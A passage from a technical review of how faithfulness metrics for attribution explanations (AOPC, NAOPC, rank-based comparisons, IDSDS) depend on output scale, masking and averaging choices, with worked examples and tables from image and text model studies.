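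The method used to remove words also has a large effect on faithfulness scores in newer models. *ICE* (2026) tested two attribution methods, attention and gradients, on seven large language models. Changing the removal method moved the faithfulness results by 8 to 44 percentage points, and the direction of the change depended on the length of the text. In nearly a third of the configurations, the explanations did worse than random ones. Because the results depend so much on the removal method, the best and worst scores found with one method cannot be used to normalize scores measured with another.

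Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether a search exploits such quirks. They ask why, if the metrics measure the quality of an explanation, we shouldn't just search for the explanation with the best score. They used beam search, with a beam size of 100, to find the ordering with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their model was a RoBERTa trained on SST-2, which is also one of Edin and colleagues' twelve models. Their search inspired the one in NAOPC.

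If the found orderings relied on a few strange inputs, small changes to the orderings should ruin their scores. Zhou and Shah added enough random noise to the ranks to swap many words. The searched explanations lost quality slightly faster than the others on some metrics, but they still had the best comprehensiveness at the highest noise level. They also did well on a metric that the search had not optimized, the share of words that must be removed to change the predicted class. That share averaged 25% for the searched order, 28% for LIME and 72% for a random order. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfits to the model only slightly, if at all.

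In another test, Zhou and Shah gave the texts random labels, planted words or sentences that revealed the label, and trained new models on these texts. Because nothing else in the texts predicts the label, a good explanation should rank the planted words highest. The next table gives the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, where the number of top-ranked words equals the number planted. In the second column, only the texts of one class had an insertion. In the last column, Zhou and Shah replaced existing words such as "a" or "the" throughout the texts of both classes, according to the label.

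| Method | One word inserted | One sentence inserted, one class only | One sentence inserted, both classes | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Single-word deletion | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The search finds the planted words far more often than chance, so high scores do not come mainly from strange inputs. But in the last two columns, other methods find more of the planted words than the search does. The explanation that the search selects, which defines the top of the scale, is therefore not always the one that best matches what the model learned. According to Zhou and Shah, this happens because removing words from a text does not turn it into one of the other class, so it does not reveal everything the model learned from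 the difference between the classes.

These results are reassuring, but they cover only one RoBERTa model on short sentences, with words deleted instead of masked. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on the AG-News models, for which the search was hardest.

### Optimized explanations as bounds

Any explanation that optimizes a metric also gives information about the limits of attainable scores. If its comprehensiveness is 0.74, the highest attainable score is at least 0.74. Alongside Zhou and Shah's raw scores, the last column of the table uses the average scores of the searched explanations, 0.740 and 0.020, as rough upper and lower limits for comprehensiveness. This only approximates NAOPC, which uses separate limits for each input.

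| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.70 |
| Single-word deletion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.28 |

LIME's score of 0.682 is close to the best the search found. Beam size had little effect on the score for this model. A beam of 1 already reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence. A beam of 100 took 4.37 seconds, still less than LIME's 4.75.

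Beam search is impractical for image pixels because a 224 by 224 image would need 2.5 billion model runs, even with a beam of 1. Møller and colleagues (October 2026) instead train a second network to predict a good ranking. Their method, Ra-NEM, assigns a value to each pixel, keeps a randomly chosen number of the top pixels, and masks the rest. Training raises the probability that the classifier assigns to its original answer when given only the remaining pixels. Selecting the top pixels provides no useful gradient because each pixel is either kept or masked, so the method adds random noise to the values and trains through a smooth approximation of the selection. For each classifier, training the second network on 10,000 images took 12 to 16 minutes.

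They measured the insertion area minus the deletion area on 1,000 other images, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.607 (Ra-NEM) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.468 (Ra-NEM) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.532 (RISE) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.506 (Ra-NEM) |

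Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the four classifiers, but on VGG16 four other methods beat it. If Ra-NEM's scores were the upper limits, RISE would get 1.35 on VGG16, well above the supposed maximum. The best score of any method is a safer choice, but it is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because more training can raise it. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM's score rose from 0.520 to 0.617 when Møller and colleagues increased the number of cut-offs sampled per image from one to eight.

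A lower bound on the best attainable score can show that an explanation is poor, but not that it is good. On ConvNeXt, RISE scores 0.253 where at least 0.468 is possible, so it reaches at most 54% of the maximum. On VGG16, RISE has the best known score, but nobody knows how much higher a better ranking could score. So the fact that RISE reaches 100% of the best known score on VGG16 and 54% on ConvNeXt doesn't show that it explains VGG16 better. Showing that would require an upper bound on the attainable score for VGG16, which no optimized explanation can provide.

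The bounds also change with the masking, as they did for text. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scores 0.466 when zeros replace the missing pixels in both curves, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. RISE scores 0.267, 0.266 and 0.198, or 57%, 62% and 76% of Ra-NEM's score. Møller and colleagues note that the methods keep the same order under all three kinds of masking.

### Use since 2025

Edin and colleagues published NAOPC at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2025 and released the code, but the method does not seem to have become common practice. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which explains the predictions of LLaMA-3.2 3B, computes AOPC after removing 5, 10 and 20% of the tokens. *DocXEval* (2026) evaluates models that read documents as text, layout and image, using AOPC and the area between the most-important-first and least-important-first curves. The drop at the empty input is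 the same for both orders, so it cancels out of that area, but the area still grows with the width of the attainable range.

Even a later paper by NAOPC's first author does not use the searched limits. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) test a new attribution method, GIM, on seven Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They divide comprehensiveness and sufficiency by the output on the full input. This is enough for their main purpose, comparing GIM with other methods on the same model, but it does not explain differences between models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, GIM's comprehensiveness is 0.59 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.43 for Gemma-2 9B. The gap could mean that GIM explains the larger model less well or that the larger model's best attainable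 score is lower.

The same question came up within a single model. When the researchers measured scores separately at each layer, all the methods did worse in the top layers. They leave open whether the explanations become less faithful there or the best and worst attainable scores change from layer to layer.

Computing time is a likely reason for not searching. The BoolQ inputs in that study average 1,184 tokens, so a beam of 5 would need about 7 million model runs per input. If the time per run is proportional to model size and text length, the search that takes ten minutes for BERT on 512 tokens would take about six days for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single BoolQ input. Treating whole sentences as features would reduce the search to about 8,000 runs for an input of 40 sentences with the same beam, but the scores would then apply to rankings of sentences instead of words.

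## Can ranks replace raw scores?

Rescaling the scores for one input never changes which of two methods does better on it. But most studies report averages over many inputs, and rescaling changes how much each input counts in the average. Suppose two attribution methods, A and B, both explain two inputs, one with an attainable range of 0 to 0.8 and the other with a range of 0 to 0.1. Rescaling both ranges to 0 to 1 makes the second input count for more in each method's average.

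| Method | Input 1 (range 0–0.8) | Input 2 (range 0–0.1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| B, raw | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| A, rescaled | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| B, rescaled | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Method A leads on the raw means, but method B leads on the rescaled ones. The raw gap between two methods on an input is the rescaled gap multiplied by the width of that input's score range, so input 1 has eight times the weight of input 2 in the raw mean. NAOPC gives both inputs the same weight.

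Equal weights are not always better, because rescaling magnifies measurement errors on inputs with narrow ranges, such as input 2.

Counting wins gives a third answer. A wins on input 1 and B wins on input 2, so the methods tie.

### Ordering first, averaging later

The rank approach orders the methods within each input or model, then compares or combines those orders. It doesn't require finding the attainable limits of the scores, because adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the order.

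Researchers also use ranks to combine metrics with different units. This requires deciding how much each metric should count, since two metrics can order the same two explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues call this disagreement rank non-equivalence.

The order of averaging and ranking matters. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) averages each method's scores over the test set, ranks the methods on each metric, and then takes the mean, median and standard deviation of those ranks. Ranking puts the metrics on a common scale, but because it happens after the scores are averaged over patients, patients with wide score ranges still count more. In the example above, this procedure would put A first.

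To test whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across models, researchers can use the Friedman test. It treats each model as a block and ranks the k methods within it. If the methods don't differ, every order is equally likely in every block, and each method's average rank should be close to the middle rank, (k + 1)/2. For N models, the test statistic is

Q = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × Σⱼ (average rank of method j − (k + 1)/2)²

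Suppose three methods have the ranks (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on four models. Their average ranks are 1.25, 2 and 2.75, so the Friedman statistic Q is 4.5. Random orders would produce a value at least this large one time in eight, so four models are too few to establish even this fairly consistent order.

The same statistic gives the mean rank correlation between pairs of models, which is [Q/(k − 1) − 1]/(N − 1), or 0.42 in this example. It would be 1 if every model produced the same order and about 0 if the orders were unrelated.

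### Rankings from 26 settings

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested how far rankings of attribution methods carry over from one setting to another. They ran eight methods on 13 pairs of network and dataset, drawn from six convolutional networks and four image datasets. For each pair, they removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured how the network's accuracy fell. They compared the rankings from these 26 test cases by Spearman's correlation, calling a value above 0.8 strong and one below 0.6 weak.

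The rankings of explanation methods often differed. When only the network changed, 2 of 18 correlations between rankings were strong, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on photographs of food. When only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 were strong. None of the nine correlations between the two removal orders was strong. On ImageNet, the method LRP ranked last for Inception-v4 when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked much higher for ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

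The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method moves from first place to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Rankings can therefore partly agree without being strongly correlated.

Rankings were much more stable within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the order after 200 passes through the data was almost the same as after 100 or 150, and slightly less similar to the order after 50. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the network changes little near the end of training, when the schedule brings the learning rate close to zero.

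Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, which fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. Its designers wanted the two removal orders to give consistent rankings. In four test cases that differed in network, dataset or removal order, ROAD produced no strong correlation. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods by insertion and deletion is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement pixels.

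When a metric uses probabilities, a model's confidence alone can reverse the order of two explanations, so a different ranking on another model doesn't necessarily mean that the methods suit the two models differently. The table gives the AOPC of two imperfect removal orders for a model that adds up evidence and applies a sigmoid, as in the earlier three-feature example. This model has four features, which carry 5, 1, 1 and 0 units of evidence.

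| Removal order | AOPC, t = 0.25 | AOPC, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1, 1, 5, 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With the less confident model (t = 0.25), removing the strongest feature early gives a better score. The output of the more confident model hardly changes until all the evidence is gone, so the second order scores better because it removes all the evidence one step sooner. Ranks therefore remove differences in the width of the range, but not every effect of the output scale. However, confidence cannot explain the results of Duan and colleagues, because they measured accuracy, which stays the same as long as the predicted classes do.

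### A leaderboard built from wins

Duan and colleagues propose a score called Meta-Rank to combine the 26 rankings. For each pair of methods, they calculate the share P of test cases in which the first beats the second, and convert it to log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. Winning three cases in four gives log-odds of 1.10. They then fit one score per method so that the differences between scores match these log-odds.

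The scores usually can't match every observed win rate exactly. If A beats B in three cases out of four and B beats C equally often, scores that fit both results imply log-odds of 2.20 for A against C, or a 90% share of wins, but the observed share may be different. With eight methods there are 28 pairs to match, so the final scores are a compromise between them.

Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLift with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early method that passes signals backwards through the network, came last with −3.97. Gradient × input's lead over Integrated Gradients corresponds to winning 56% of cases, or about 15 of 26, which is too close to a tie to choose between them.

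The gap of 6.29 between first and last is too large to take literally. It corresponds to one loss in about 540 cases, and there were only 26. When one method beats another in every case, the log-odds are infinite, so the calculation needs a cap, and the size of the largest gaps depends on that cap. The cases also overlap, since each network and dataset appears with both removal orders, so they provide less information than 26 independent tests.

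### Agreement between inputs

Rankings can also show whether a metric is consistent across inputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed such a check for video classifiers in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*. It assumes that a map from a reasonable method should beat a random map, and that a group of methods should be ranked in the same order on every input.

One approach is to compute the rank correlation of the methods' scores for each pair of inputs, then take a weighted average of these correlations. An input's weight is the share of methods that beat a random map on it, and a pair's weight is the product of its two inputs' weights, so inputs on which most methods do worse than a random map count for little. Suppose three inputs have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. If the correlation is 0.9 between the first two, 0.1 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second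 and third, the plain average is 0.40 and the weighted average is 0.67.

Deletion was much less reliable than insertion. In one comparison, random maps had a better average deletion score than Grad-CAM. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect this is because scattered deletions can greatly change the network's output even when a person would still recognize the picture. They used only insertion in their main comparison.

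Because the check uses ranks, inputs with wide score ranges cannot dominate it. But the second assumption is questionable. A method may work better on some inputs than on others, and a metric that detected this would have lower reliability. A metric can also be consistent without measuring faithfulness. Li, Wang and colleagues observed that smooth, continuous maps tend to get higher insertion scores, and a constant bias toward such maps would rank the methods in the same order on every video whether or not the maps were faithful.

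### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) is a larger test of whether rankings carry over. It ran 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, or backbones, with the same 1,000 images and the same settings. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other seven backbones are transformers of various designs, including a hybrid of convolution and attention. Two attention-based methods work only on ViT-B/16, so the statistical tests cover the other eleven.

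For the faithfulness correlation, one of its two measures of faithfulness, the benchmark blacked out 20 random subsets of 224 features per image, each covering less than 0.5% of the picture. The average scores for the methods and backbones ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the scores of individual images had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25. A correlation over 20 subsets would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 even if the attributions were unrelated to the output changes, so the score for a single image is almost useless for judging its explanation.

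The benchmark concludes that the metric cannot rank methods under this protocol, partly because all the averages lie well within the spread of single-image scores. But an average over 1,000 images varies much less than a single score. If the errors are independent, its standard error is about 0.008, and the most extreme averages are around ten standard errors from zero. Some of the differences on a given backbone may therefore be real, but they may also come from errors that many images share. Repeating the test with other random subsets could reveal such errors, but the benchmark used only one random seed.

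The second metric, the faithfulness estimate, has larger but contradictory averages. The next table shows them for five of the eleven methods, and its last row shows each method's average rank among all eleven.

| Backbone | Plain gradients | RISE | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.138 | 0.170 | 0.229 | 0.107 | 0.015 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.050 | 0.089 | 0.013 | −0.034 | −0.051 |
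| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.030 | −0.248 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.228 | −0.009 | −0.005 | −0.269 | −0.255 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.307 | 0.065 | −0.093 | −0.328 | −0.162 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.044 | 0.134 | −0.005 | −0.037 | 0.037 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.114 | 0.243 | 0.149 | 0.132 | 0.097 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.038 |
| Average rank | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

Ten of the eleven methods have a positive average score on some backbones and a negative one on others. Grad-CAM has the best score on ResNet-50 but a negative one on MaxViT-S. Plain gradients rank first on four backbones and ninth on ViT-B/16. Some negative scores may come from the benchmark's use of absolute values, which makes evidence against the predicted class look like evidence for it.

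The Friedman test, with the backbones as blocks, gave the following results. The corrected p-values account for the five tests the benchmark ran. The last column gives the mean rank correlation between backbones, calculated from the test statistic.

| Metric | Property | Statistic | p | Corrected p | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 8.6 | 0.57 | 1 | −0.02 |
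| Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness | 22.9 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Pointing game | Localization | 34.6 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Max-sensitivity | Robustness | 36.8 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 61.6 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.74 |

The benchmark's own correlation, 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), is for the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside a box around the object. Unrelated rankings would give a value near 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation is only 0.17. These figures show how far the methods' success at pointing to objects carries over between backbones. They don't measure faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background, and a faithful map can then miss the object. On each of the two faithfulness metrics, the rankings agree even less across backbones.

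The benchmark goes too far in treating the p-value of 0.57 as support for a genuine lack of difference between the methods under the faithfulness correlation. The test measures whether the same methods tend to lead on all backbones, so it would also find no significant difference if each backbone had its own real order. It also has little power with eight backbones. In the follow-up pairwise comparisons, two methods' average ranks must differ by 5.34 places, on a scale from 1 to 11, for the difference to be significant. The benchmark does apply this caution to the faithfulness estimate, whose result it calls inconclusive.

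The backbones also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the results don't show whether architecture or size changes the rankings. The metric may matter too, since Hesse and colleagues found more stable rankings with IDSDS.

### Standardizing within each model

Other benchmarks keep more information than ranks do. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares attribution methods on nine image networks and five language models. Within each model, it converts every metric to z-scores by subtracting the mean over the methods and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds the z-scores of five metrics, reversing the sign of infidelity because lower infidelity is better.

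Z-scores preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between methods on one model, but they make every gap look important. The published scores for ResNet-50 show this. "Consensus" is the similarity between an explanation and the average explanation from several models, and "planted patches" measures whether an explanation finds patches designed to determine the label. The last two columns contain sums recalculated from the rounded scores.

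| Method | AOPC, most important first | Area between curves | Consensus | Infidelity (lower is better) | Planted patches | Sum of z-scores | Sum without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 | 1.19 | −0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 | −0.72 | 0.51 |

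All three methods find the planted patches almost perfectly, so their scores on this metric differ by only 0.001. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these gaps into z-score differences large enough to decide the overall result. Grad-CAM wins when this metric is included, and SmoothGrad wins when it is left out. Ranks would have the same problem, because a gap of 0.001 would count as a full place.

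The z-scores for each model add up to zero apart from rounding. For VGG16, the sums are 3.8 for Integrated Gradients, 1.4 for SmoothGrad and −5.2 for Grad-CAM. The sum for Integrated Gradients is only 1.6 on ResNet-152, which means that its lead over the other two methods, relative to their spread, is larger on VGG16. It does not necessarily explain VGG16 better.

Li, Du and colleagues compare models by the standard deviation of their unstandardized scores across methods. They call a model with a small spread insensitive and suggest that the spread roughly estimates how hard a model is to explain. VGG16 was the most sensitive on almost every metric. But the spread also depends on the range of attainable scores. If every ordering of a model's features scores between 0.40 and 0.45, the methods' scores must be close together, however well or badly the methods explain the model.

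### Averaging models before ranking

LATEC, the benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It tests the methods on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three architectures and three datasets for each. For every combination, it normalizes the scores of 50 inputs and takes their median. It averages these medians over models and datasets, and only then ranks the methods on each metric.

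LATEC averages scores before ranking, whereas Meta-Rank ranks within each test case first. LATEC's order avoids treating a tiny lead on one model as a full win. But the normalization must put the models on the same scale, or those with a wide range will count more in the average. One passage describes normalization by metric and dataset, which would leave differences in scale between models. The flow chart shows a separate normalization for every combination of method, model, dataset and metric. Taken literally, this would set each method's own worst score to 0 and its best to 1. A method that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 could then look the same as one that scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

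LATEC reports that rankings usually generalize well across architectures, except for LRP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM's relatives. Its apparent disagreement with Duan and colleagues is partly a difference in wording. The correlation between convolutional networks and transformers, calculated from LATEC's average faithfulness ranks for images, is 0.72 for the 14 methods that work on both, which Duan and colleagues would call moderate. LATEC also averages over 11 metrics and three datasets before comparing architectures, which cancels much of the noise in a single test case.

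Averaging ranks can hide disagreement between metrics. LRP Attention, a method for transformers, has an average faithfulness rank of 7.5 for images, slightly better than the middle of the 17 ranks. Yet it ranks first on three metrics, sixteenth on two and last on one. LATEC therefore reports the standard deviation of each method's ranks alongside the mean. Across all the methods, faithfulness metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only 44% of the tests on images.

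### What ranks leave out

Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, so a method's one serious failure counts no more than any of its small wins, even when all inputs have the same range.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose A beats B on one input and B beats A on another, so that their average ranks tie. If the comparison then includes three similar methods that rank below both on the first input and between B and A on the second, A has ranks 1 and 5 and B has ranks 2 and 1. B now has the better average rank, 1.5 against 3, although neither method's scores have changed. This matters in practice because benchmarks often include several closely related methods. In LATEC, the rankings of Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and DeepLift are very strongly correlated.

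The main problem with using ranks to compare models is that every model has one method in first place and one in last, however faithful the explanations are. If three methods reach 90, 85 and 80% of the attainable score on one model and 20, 15 and 10% on another, their ranks are identical on both. The average rank of all the methods is necessarily the same on every model, so it cannot show that one model is better explained than another. Ranking first also does not show that an explanation is faithful. LATEC is explicitly limited to comparing methods.

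Including random orderings in the ranking can supply some of the missing information. The share of random orderings that an explanation beats, counting ties as half, has the same meaning on every model. SHAP's attribution beats 92% of random orderings on the OR model and 58% on the AND model. In the three-feature example, the middle ordering scores 50% at every level of confidence, whereas its NAOPC rose from 0.52 to 0.98.

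On longer inputs, however, this share soon stops distinguishing good explanations from mediocre ones. With 36 ignored features added to the spread model, an explanation that places six of them ahead of the four useful features still beats about 98% of random orderings, although its NAOPC is only 0.84. On a real text or image, most reasonable methods would score close to 100%, and the differences between models would again be hard to see.

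## Can a metric avoid the output scale altogether?

Ranking attribution methods removes the output scale, but it also hides how faithful the explanations are. A correlation keeps that information by comparing the attributions for one image with the drops in output when parts of that image are removed. Each model gets its own score on the same scale from −1 to 1.

Hesse and colleagues used this idea in the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), which they designed to compare image classifiers. They divide an image into 16 equal patches and delete one by setting its pixels to zero. They record how far the logit of the target class falls, then put the patch back and repeat with the next one. They also add up the attributions inside each patch. The image's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and IDSDS is the average of these scores over the ImageNet evaluation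 set.

Stretching the output leaves the score unchanged because only the order of the drops matters. Suppose four patches carry 3, 2, 1 and 0 units of evidence, and a model multiplies the total by t to get the logit, as in the earlier three-feature example. The attribution below wrongly swaps the second and third patches.

| Patch | Attribution | Logit drop, t = 0.25 | Logit drop, t = 1 | Probability drop, t = 0.25 | Probability drop, t = 1 |
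|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.138 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean drop | | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Greater confidence makes the mean drop four times larger in logits and four times smaller in probabilities, but the correlation stays at 0.8. When the attribution is correct, the number of features a model uses doesn't affect the correlation either. The spread and concentrated linear models both get a correlation of 1, although their comprehensiveness was 0.75 and 0.90. A random attribution has an average correlation of 0 on both models.

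However, ranks don't reflect the size of an error. Swapping the top two features lowers the correlation to 0.8 on both linear models. On the concentrated model, the swap confuses weights of 0.7 and 0.2, a much worse mistake than confusing 0.4 and 0.3 on the spread model.

The score also favours methods that resemble the test. An attribution method that deletes the same 16 patches one at a time would get a perfect 1 by definition. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) found a milder case with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples the model's outputs on inputs with deleted parts. KernelSHAP was the strongest method on IDSDS, but it was weaker than two competitors when the test used other kinds of intervention on a second dataset.

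### Fine-tuning the model first

Ordinary classifiers are rarely trained on images with a missing patch, so their output may drop because the image is unusual rather than because content was lost. Hesse and colleagues therefore fine-tune each network for 30 passes through the training data, with one random patch deleted in half of the images. This matches the test, which compares the intact image with each of the 16 deletions. Because the deleted patch is chosen at random, its position gives no hint about the class. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method.

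The resulting score describes the fine-tuned network, which may differ from the original. Hesse and colleagues give evidence that the difference is small. Accuracy on intact images changed by between −0.67 and +1.31 percentage points for ten of the eleven networks. The probability of the target class differed by 0.049 on average between the original ResNet-50 and the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16. For Grad-CAM's maps, the corresponding differences were 0.047 and 0.193. Randomly chosen channels in the last convolutional layer also responded most strongly to much the same images before and after fine-tuning.

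Comparing two separately trained ResNet-50s would be a stricter test than comparing different architectures. Fine-tuning also affected some networks more than others. BagNet-33, the eleventh network, gained 4.16 points of accuracy on intact images. When the most damaging patch was missing, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12 points for ResNet-50 and by 7 for the transformer ViT-B/16.

### Methods and architectures

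Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. The table shows a selection of them for ResNet-50. It also includes results from the same single-deletion test before fine-tuning and from a conventional test that removes patches cumulatively. Higher is better in all three columns.

| Method | IDSDS | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | Cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random reference image | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
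| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference image | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradients, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.188 |

Explanation methods that can be applied to any network scored at most 0.255. Two networks designed to be explainable scored higher with their built-in explanations. B-cos, a modified ResNet-50, scored 0.314, and BagNet-33, which adds up class evidence from regions of 33 by 33 pixels, scored 0.797.

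Fine-tuning lowered Grad-CAM's score by 0.106 and barely changed the best method's score, so the two swapped places. The rankings of all the methods before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89. Hesse and colleagues trust the later ranking more because the network had by then been trained on images like the test images. Changes in the features the network uses could also have contributed to the difference in rankings.

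Networks were compared by whether most attribution methods scored higher on one than on another. Most scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and higher on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 50, 101 and 152 layers, and were also lower on a wider ResNet-50. Removing batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, raised the scores, and removing the remaining constant terms raised most of them further. The effects of depth and normalization also appeared in VGG networks.

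The best IDSDS score on each network tended to fall as the network's accuracy rose. Hesse and colleagues interpret this as large-scale evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered the score more than adding width did.

Sampling noise cannot explain these differences. The correlation for a random ranking of 16 patches has a standard deviation of 0.26, and averaging over 50,000 images reduces this to about 0.001. Hesse and colleagues also varied the settings and compared the resulting rankings of methods on ResNet-50.

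| Change | Rank correlation between method rankings |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds for fine-tuning | at least 0.996 |
| Random pixels instead of zeros | 0.99 |
| Blur instead of zeros | 0.96 |
| 4 patches instead of 16 | 0.93 |
| 64 patches instead of 16 | 0.90 |

These results support comparisons of methods more than comparisons of networks. They do not show whether VGG-16 would still beat ViT-B/16 with blurred patches or with 64 patches. The seeds varied only the fine-tuning, which started from pretrained weights, so two independently trained ResNet-50s could differ more. The score also depends on the number of patches (with 64, most methods fall between 0 and 0.06), so scores from studies with different grids are not comparable.

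### Patches that do not act alone

Edin and colleagues suspect that correlation metrics fail when features interact, as AOPC does, because they rely on the assumption that each feature has its own importance. In their OR model, deleting any single feature changes nothing, so all four drops are 0 and the correlation is undefined. In their AND model, the drops are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. SHAP gives both models the same attribution, which gets a perfect score of 1 on the AND model.

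If a model's inputs are partly redundant, the rank correlation can even be negative. For 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × x₃, SHAP gives attributions of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Deleting each input on its own lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.3. The rank correlation between the attributions and these drops is −1, the worst possible, although x₁ and x₂ together account for most of the output.

Hesse and colleagues accept that single deletion treats the patches as independent. They argue that every explanation simplifies the network and that no single level of simplification is correct. This defence is reasonable when comparing methods on one network, but weaker when comparing networks, because patches interact more in some networks than in others.

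When patches are nearly equal in importance, small attribution errors can change their order, so a method with the same absolute errors can score very differently on two networks, even though a perfect score is possible on both. Suppose the true drops are 4, 3, 2 and 1 on one network and 2.65, 2.55, 2.45 and 2.35 on another, and an attribution method misjudges the four patches by −0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.2 on both. The order stays correct on the first network, giving a rank correlation of 1, but changes enough on the second to give a rank correlation of 0.

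The accuracies Hesse and colleagues report for their fine-tuned networks suggest that this could matter. Each image in the third column of the table is missing its most damaging patch.

| Network | Accuracy, intact images (%) | Accuracy, worst patch deleted (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.07 | 46.31 | 25.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.55 | 43.42 | 27.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92 | 53.97 | 22.95 |
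| ResNet-101 | 77.90 | 55.90 | 22.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78 | 57.52 | 21.26 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47 | 57.68 | 20.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.74 | 64.55 | 18.19 |
| BagNet-33 | 68.37 | 55.21 | 13.16 |

In every comparison of architecture, depth or width, the network with the lower IDSDS also lost less accuracy when its worst patch was deleted. Its patches may be more redundant, which would make the logit drop from deleting any one patch smaller and the order of the drops harder to predict. However, accuracy is only a rough guide to these drops, and the more accurate networks may have more evidence than they need.

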